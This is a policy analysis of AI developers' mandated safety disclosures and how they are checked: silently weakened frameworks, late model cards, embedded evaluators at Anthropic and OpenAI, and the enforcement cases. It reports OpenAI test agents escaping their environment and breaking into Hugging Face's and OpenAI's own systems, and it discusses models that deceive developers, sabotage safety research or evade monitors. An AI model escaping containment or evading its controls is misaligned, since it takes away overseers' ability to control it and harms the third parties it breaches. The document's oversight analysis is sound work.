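Zhu considers two explanations. Changelog writers may describe the revision by theme and lose track of individual promises, but that alone would not make them vaguer about the promises that were weakened. Organisations may also advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen. This fits the pattern better, but it doesn't prove intent, because the writers may simply be keen on the new measures. The result looks much like creative accounting by governments. Researchers could link those accounting tricks to elections, but nobody has found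 a comparable sign of motive here.

A weaker public document doesn't always mean weaker safety work. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might simplify the document while tightening its internal processes. There can also be good reasons to drop a promise. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A looser rule might therefore lead to more honest test results. That is an argument for changing the rule, but the company could still tell people exactly what it had changed.

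### How firm are the figures?

Zhu was the only human who coded the commitments. A version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first pass, and Claude models did all the reliability checks. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements, so the checks mostly test whether different readers apply Zhu's rules the same way.

Two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material, but less on whether the developer had announced it. On a sample of fifty commitments, their agreement with Zhu on the second question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

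The lenient rate is especially sensitive to these judgements. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed rows, mostly because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, so it is the safer figure. But the strict rate was 49 percent when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of individual commitments.

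There is also no benchmark from another industry, so nobody can say whether 64 percent is unusually high. The individual examples are more reliable than the totals, because anyone can check them by reading both versions of a passage and the account that came with them.

### Why a justification is not a list

SB 53 requires a justification for material changes, and the EU's Code of Practice a changelog that says how and why the framework changed. A developer can meet either requirement with a general explanation. Microsoft's line about "regulatory obligations" gives a reason for the new review schedule without saying what the schedule was or is. (The new interval of twelve months happens to be the minimum in both SB 53 and the Code, so a legal minimum may have displaced a stricter voluntary practice.)

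The problem grows with the size of the revision. One sentence about "evolving threat models" could justify one change or fifty, and a reader would have to compare the documents line by line to find out how many there were. Zhu found a strict rate of 60 percent in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by, but there is no sign that the duty to justify changes has made developers' accounts more complete.

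Gaps in the law allow most of this, but xAI may have broken the law by not explaining its changes. Its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025), states that it complies with SB 53. xAI replaced that framework in June 2026, when SB 53 already required developers to publish a justification for material changes. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the new version and found no explanation of them. SB 53 does not define "material", which makes it harder to say whether xAI broke the rule.

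Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline would show the changes almost automatically, but it wouldn't separate important edits from punctuation fixes or show whether a commitment became stronger or weaker. In Europe, regulators could do some of this themselves, because developers that sign the Code must send the AI Office each updated framework within five business days.

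### Withdrawn and replaced documents

Even a perfect changelog is hard to check without the earlier versions of the document. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53, has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu looked for the first three, they were no longer on the site that hosts the framework. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories in March 2026, but readers can't see whether the new tiers are looser.

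The record contains no explanation of why the old versions disappeared. Their absence could be an oversight, which SB 53 does little to prevent because its rule on changes covers only the new text and the justification. A finance ministry would create the same problem if it restated its debt and took down the old accounts. Researchers could date Senegal's missing loans only by comparing old and new editions of the debt statistics.

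Developers have also replaced files without changing the version number. Zhu found nine cases, and in eight of them the changes were immaterial. For example, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft fixed text that had displayed badly.

The ninth case was different. In March 2025 Meta changed its framework but still called it version 1.1. It deleted words from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available. It also reworded the condition under which it would not release a model. Somebody must have chosen the new wording, but that doesn't show that Meta wanted to hide the changes. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code existed yet. Heald criticised British officials for a similar habit of changing the definition of public spending, which makes figures from different years hard to compare.

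### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised governments to publish safety information about its models (Fortune, 2025). A policy expert quoted by Fortune called the six-page card that followed "meager". Google denied breaking its commitments and said a fuller report would come with the final version. A longer document appeared in late June, months after the full release (Fortune, 2025). In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a card, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

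Google knew that its report was still to come, so the delay was deliberate. It may have had no bad results to hide and just wanted to launch quickly. The effect is similar to a government recording a delivery late, because the information is missing when people most want to use it.

SB 53 now requires a report at release, but a developer can still argue that it hasn't released a new model. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". The company told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said it had run further safety tests. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had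 already been running on the new model. The timing makes this plausible, but Google has not confirmed it.

A developer can also publish a report on time but leave out information it promised to include. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the company's next three major releases, ending with GPT-6 Astra in September, contained no tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, whose wording it had called "ambiguous" in an earlier dispute, according to Fortune (2026). The Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it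 complies with the law and that the newer document explains how its existing practices fit the legal requirements. OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen the older framework deliberately, but it is unclear why it omitted the promised tiers.

Training data summaries in the European Union have similar omissions. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries in the week that enforcement began, many of them on hard-to-find pages. No developer named the specific websites it collected data from, although the official template asks for them, so a gap in the law doesn't explain the omission.

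The count of 20 missing summaries is less certain. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it may not have needed a second one if Sol is a variant of Luna. Google issued a single document for a whole family of models, even where they differed significantly. Tanzania similarly published school funding figures that were too aggregated to check for any one school.

### Redactions and models that stay inside the company

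Outsiders can't tell how sparingly developers redact their public documents under SB 53 without seeing the unredacted versions. Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI's August 2025 framework said only that the company "may" show those versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies. The law doesn't require a routine check, and there is no good evidence yet on whether anyone exploits this gap. A marked redaction at least shows readers that something was removed, whereas the budget portal Peixoto examined gave no sign that most of an institution's spending was missing.

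The public learns even less about models that companies use internally. Developers increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model. If such a model behaved badly, it could tamper with safety research or insert a weakness into its successor before any customer had used either model.

Lawmakers knowingly left this gap. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential. Developers must still publish how they approach these risks, but the public cannot see the results of the assessments.

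The confidential summaries may not contain much either. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information developers should give about internal models. They suggest starting with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor for, and how will it respond?
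- How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?

Developers can legitimately keep some of the answers private, since details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. But they already volunteer some information. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview before using it widely inside the company, and that staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from the model.

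Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check. But they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that regulators could later use against them. This seems optimistic when the public can't see the summaries and the state has no routine way to compare them with the models. Mozambique's hidden loans also left a written record, but the lenders who held it had no duty to show it to citizens.

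Outside checks are possible, though. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of these risks. SB 53 did not require them to take part, and any company could have refused.

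## Who reads and checks what AI developers disclose?

The people who read AI safety disclosures closely are mostly researchers, small non-profits and journalists, who can embarrass a developer but can't force it to do anything. California and the European Union have public bodies with more power, though it is unclear how well California's could check a technical claim. In late 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can see far more than the public, but only because the companies invited them.

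### Readers outside government

The Midas Project runs the AI Policy Watchtower, a log of edits to AI companies' policy documents. It includes edits that the companies did not announce, so it can alert a reporter when a company removes a promise. But, as Zhu points out, the log has no defined measure of unannounced edits, so it can't show how common they are.

Measuring this takes a lot of work. Zhu had to recover fourteen files from the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, and could not retrieve three versions known to exist. The collection is now public, so other researchers won't have to start from scratch.

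The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores disclosures one question at a time. OpenAI's documentation for its o3 and o4-mini models lists public data, data from partners, and information from users and trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this a zero on the question of how the company acquires its data. Watchdogs can also question companies directly. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed OpenAI, the company named its outside testers, including METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British AI safety institutes.

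Journalists bring these findings to a wider audience, and companies respond to the coverage. Google and OpenAI, for example, both defended themselves when reporters asked about late or incomplete documents. Losing investors or business customers could hurt a developer more than a $1 million fine, but there is little public evidence that safety frameworks influence either group.

There seem to be no published figures for what any of these groups spend on reading safety disclosures. The amounts are probably small, since Zhu was the only human who coded the framework changes.

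### The public bodies that receive the filings

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential filings under SB 53, is better known for coordinating responses to wildfires and earthquakes. There seems to be no public figure for how many of its staff read AI filings, or for their budget. It has at least one specialist, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing laws like SB 53, lists a co-writer who now works there. Two other contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for a small pool of experts.

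Ziosi and colleagues think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims. They also discuss how to implement the law, such as how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports need attention first.

Reading the filings is much easier than checking them. If eight large developers each sent a summary every three months, the office would receive 32 a year, which one or two specialists could read. But METR recently spent 11 weeks examining a single question at Anthropic. At that pace, one team would need 88 weeks to examine the same question at all eight companies.

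The state attorney general can sue large developers and has a general power to subpoena records in an investigation. To use these powers well, the office needs people who can tell whether a company ran the tests it promised. The number of such people it has does not seem to be public.

The European Commission said in 2025 that the EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, though many work on matters other than safety, such as research and innovation. That year the Commission sought bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety. The evaluator METR provides technical assistance to the AI Office and belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. Public bodies therefore get some of their expertise from an organization that depends on developers for access.

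### METR at Anthropic

METR found faults in Anthropic's safety reporting even before it had staff inside the company. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, but the sample was too small and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

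Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to these evaluators as they would to colleagues, and compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

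Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian news report, quotes the main terms. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic had more control over METR's earlier work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

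METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR shared its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than the one in its October announcement.

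For the earlier review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, while the later team saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data. A developer that shows an evaluator more may also want to keep more out of the published report.

The access still revealed something that outsiders could not have found. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than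 two".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, but readers could not see how close that estimate was to two. SB 53 does not require anyone to compare a developer's public statements with its private estimates.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months later.

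METR acknowledged that the redactions made readers rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders can't repeat an analysis without seeing the data. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Is METR independent enough?

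In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many such relationships would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

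METR's ties to Anthropic are a concern, although it has published findings that were awkward for the company. But it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low in every review described here where it gave a view on that risk. It will be a harder test of METR's independence if it concludes that the risk is high and that Anthropic should delay a valuable model.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic announced its terms a month after Gyges wrote, and its promise not to veto reports addresses part of the objection. But METR can't compel Anthropic to follow its advice, and it had to rely on Anthropic's cooperation for the November assessment because the company could refuse individual requests for information.

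### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has a more limited task than METR has at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed during its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
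- Transluce will assess how good OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations are.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks. A Brazilian municipal audit takes 10 to 15 people a week or two, or 10 to 30 person-weeks. Apollo's team did more work than such an audit takes, but it had to assess a far more complicated organisation.

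OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are more restrictive about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but may not publish any results about them. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may be able to act on them, but the public will learn no more about internal models than it does under SB 53.

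Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access pledged by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire reportedly declined to discuss being bought by OpenAI for more than $5 billion.

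 The Information, whose reporting Mowshowitz cites, says Goodfire thought it could be more valuable on its own.

Transluce's six weeks began in early December, so none of this work is likely to produce a full public report before 2027.

### Who chooses and pays the checker?

The table compares two of these voluntary arrangements with the audits that Illinois will require.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Illinois auditor, from 2028 |
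|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff | The developer |
| Who pays? | METR accepts no payment | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | The developer, but payment can't depend on the result |
| What can the checker see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | What OpenAI approves | Everything reasonably necessary |
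| What can the developer keep out of the public report? | Narrow categories defined in advance | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models | Whatever the law lets it redact |
| Does the law require a checker? | No | No | Yes, every year |

Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on developers for access. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models that it did without the companies' involvement, which was possible because anyone can download those models' weights. An evaluator that loses access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's unreleased models can't assess them this way.

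Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who uses the company's laptops, offices and data probably cannot be fully operationally independent.

In 2025, California considered giving verifiers a formal legal role. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its models. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

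The bill would have let the state reject unqualified verifiers and withdraw approval from those that lost their independence. But developers would still have chosen among the approved verifiers, giving verifiers a reason to be lenient to attract customers. Even a lenient verifier's certificate would have been valuable to a developer because of the legal defence. Illinois has since gone further in one respect by making outside audits compulsory.

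### Employees as a source

Employees can notice problems that an evaluator never thinks to ask about. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of employees who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who finds a falsified safety test may not qualify if their job doesn't include assessing or managing critical risks.

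Even a safety researcher's position can be uncertain, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

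The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, even to a safety organisation. But if employees don't know which conversations could get them fired, they may tell evaluators less.

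SB 53 might not have helped even if Korbak's account is correct, because it doesn't protect reports to a private non-profit such as METR. There is also no public evidence that Korbak was reporting the kind of violation or danger the law covers.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also bars Apollo from publishing what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But if only one employee knows about a problem and has no documents to prove it, OpenAI can keep the details out of Apollo's report by declining to confirm them. Apollo could then disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

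### How these checks compare with budget audits

AI disclosure now meets some of the conditions that helped budget transparency work. A few skilled intermediaries check what developers disclose, and at Anthropic and OpenAI some of them can compare the company's claims with internal records. They can also publish unfavourable findings, though not always the evidence. But developers choose their own checkers, whereas Italian municipalities' finances improved after auditors were drawn at random. Developers also know when the checkers are coming, while Brazilian mayors didn't know when they would be audited. The biggest gap may be that findings don't reliably reach someone who can impose a penalty. Brazil's auditors sent their reports to prosecutors, and India's Dalit campaigners had allies in parliament. Transluce will send its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but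 California's attorney general may see only the redacted version.

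## Has any AI developer been held to account through a mandated disclosure?

No AI developer has visibly been held to account through a mandated disclosure. There seems to be no record of a fine under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, or under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August. California is suing OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several other states are pursuing AI developers, but these cases grew mostly out of a cyberattack and OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT, and they rest mainly on older consumer protection laws. The largest visible effect of the documents SB 53 requires is that OpenAI had to explain what a clause in its safety framework meant.

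### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which means OpenAI thought the model could help someone cause serious harm.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, which would violate the law.

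The dispute came down to what triggers the safeguards:

- The Midas Project's reading: a high cybersecurity rating is enough.
- OpenAI's reading: the model must have a high rating and also be able to work independently for long periods.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also said the model had not shown this kind of long-range autonomy. But OpenAI has no definitive way to measure that ability, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for working autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous.

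Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it invites suspicion because the company decided what its own rule meant in the same report that applied the rule to a new product. A finance minister who defined "deficit" on the day of the budget would invite similar suspicion. But a court might find it hard to say that OpenAI broke a promise whose meaning was unclear.

OpenAI could also have avoided the problem by changing the framework before the release and publishing a justification. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, change it when necessary, and not break it or lie about it.

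The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, it does not seem to have announced any action over the complaint. It may still be investigating, or it may have decided that OpenAI's reading was reasonable.

This is the clearest case of someone using a mandated document as lawmakers intended. The Midas Project could make its accusation without a leak, by comparing the framework with what OpenAI published about the model. OpenAI then had to defend itself in the press, which is soft accountability in Fox's terms. There is no sign that the accusation harmed OpenAI or changed the release.

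### A cyberattack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Supporters of AI safety laws had warned about this sort of loss of control, but California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

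This is partly because the law requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage was also far below the $1 billion that would make the incident a catastrophe under the law.

Only one category requires no harm, and it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The attack may not fit that category, because finding a hole in a test environment isn't necessarily deception. The category also excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, and this was a test of hacking ability.

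The public learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. The company disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous agent had reached its internal datasets and credentials, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved, according to Benzinga's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI Over ‘Rogue AI’ Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

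A lower threshold might not have brought the news out any sooner. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident has no effect until then. Budget disclosure has a similar limit, because a finance ministry can't publish a debt that a state-owned company has hidden from it.

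On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect their systems better throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

The monitoring proposal addresses unnoticed incidents, but OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as one in which the model's conduct could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. California says OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. An attack like that could fall outside the definition, although a model that can take over its developer's systems is at least as worrying as one that steals data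 from someone else.

OpenAI may also gain from stricter rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive, who points out that smaller competitors may find the costs harder to absorb. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The proposal could still be good, but lawmakers shouldn't treat the company's support as proof that the rules are strict enough.

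### What California learned by subpoena

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Pennsylvania had already joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI, as *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) announced. Alabama had also issued its own subpoena on August 24, and neither Pennsylvania nor Alabama needed a law like SB 53 to act.

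On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose most of them, unless they hurt someone or fell into one of the law's other narrow categories. The larger number came out because an official with legal powers asked for it.

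Even those powers had limits. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on these allegations. Xinhua reports that OpenAI said the July attack had not affected its customer data or services. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

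The case could still depend on a mandated document. California alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. If some of those assurances appeared in the framework that SB 53 requires, the law would have helped supply the evidence, but the introduction to the complaint does not identify where OpenAI made them. The title page cites the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53, but the state could still invoke SB 53 because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws.

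The possible penalty depends on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it found that each defendant had misled a million users and counted each user separately, the total would be $5 billion. The court orders California wants may matter more than the money, since they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models.

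Bonta also has influence over OpenAI through a binding agreement he signed in 2025, when he was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring. The agreement included security commitments, one of which was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Like the American banks that needed approval for a merger, OpenAI accepted these commitments when it wanted the state's clearance.

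### Where the other cases get their evidence

The FTC's investigation and the other lawsuits also show little sign of relying on the new disclosure laws. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Legal basis | Main evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman, June 2026 | Deceptive and unfair practices, public nuisance | Advertisements, social media posts, news reports, users' experiences |
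| FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Unfair or deceptive practices | Documents and testimony the agency has demanded |
| Four advocacy groups against five developers, November 2026 | Unfair competition | Executives' statements, news reports, a securities filing |
| California against OpenAI, November 2026 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | The company's safety assurances, its admissions to investigators |

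Florida's case is mainly about ordinary users. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarises the claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and offered instructions to children considering suicide. To show what OpenAI promised, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) quotes posts that assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm. The posts and advertisements reached far more people than a safety framework, so they are better evidence that the company misled consumers.

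Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14 over similar claims, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). Most of the harms in these cases would fall outside SB 53 because they happened to one person at a time.

The FTC's investigation is also about consumer protection. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports at the end of September that the agency was likely to escalate it. According to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Like California, the agency is using its power to demand records that the companies have not published.

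Advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12 to halt further AI development, LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the registration statement that Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. This is a mandated disclosure, but under a much older kind of law than AI disclosure mandates. In that statement, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

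A company would be unlikely to volunteer that sentence in a safety framework. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a company left out of its registration statement, so its lawyers have good reason to include the worst possibilities. A frank admission in a safety framework may help a regulator or a campaign group, while leaving it out will rarely hurt the company. But companies often list every risk they can think of in securities filings, which protects them from lawsuits without telling readers which dangers are likely.

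A company's voluntary admissions can also be used against it in court. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida cites OpenAI's own statement from April 2025 that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". A lawyer who saw that admission cited in a lawsuit might advise the next company to say less. That risk is one of the better arguments for a mandate, since a company gains less from silence when all its competitors have to disclose the same facts.

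### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, an older AI disclosure law, shows what can happen when enforcement is weak. Employers that use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

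The published summary compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law doesn't set an acceptable ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result, keep using the tool, and still comply.

Few employers published anything. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had students check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18, or about 5 percent, and notices to candidates for 13. The other 95 percent didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that its tool is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool.

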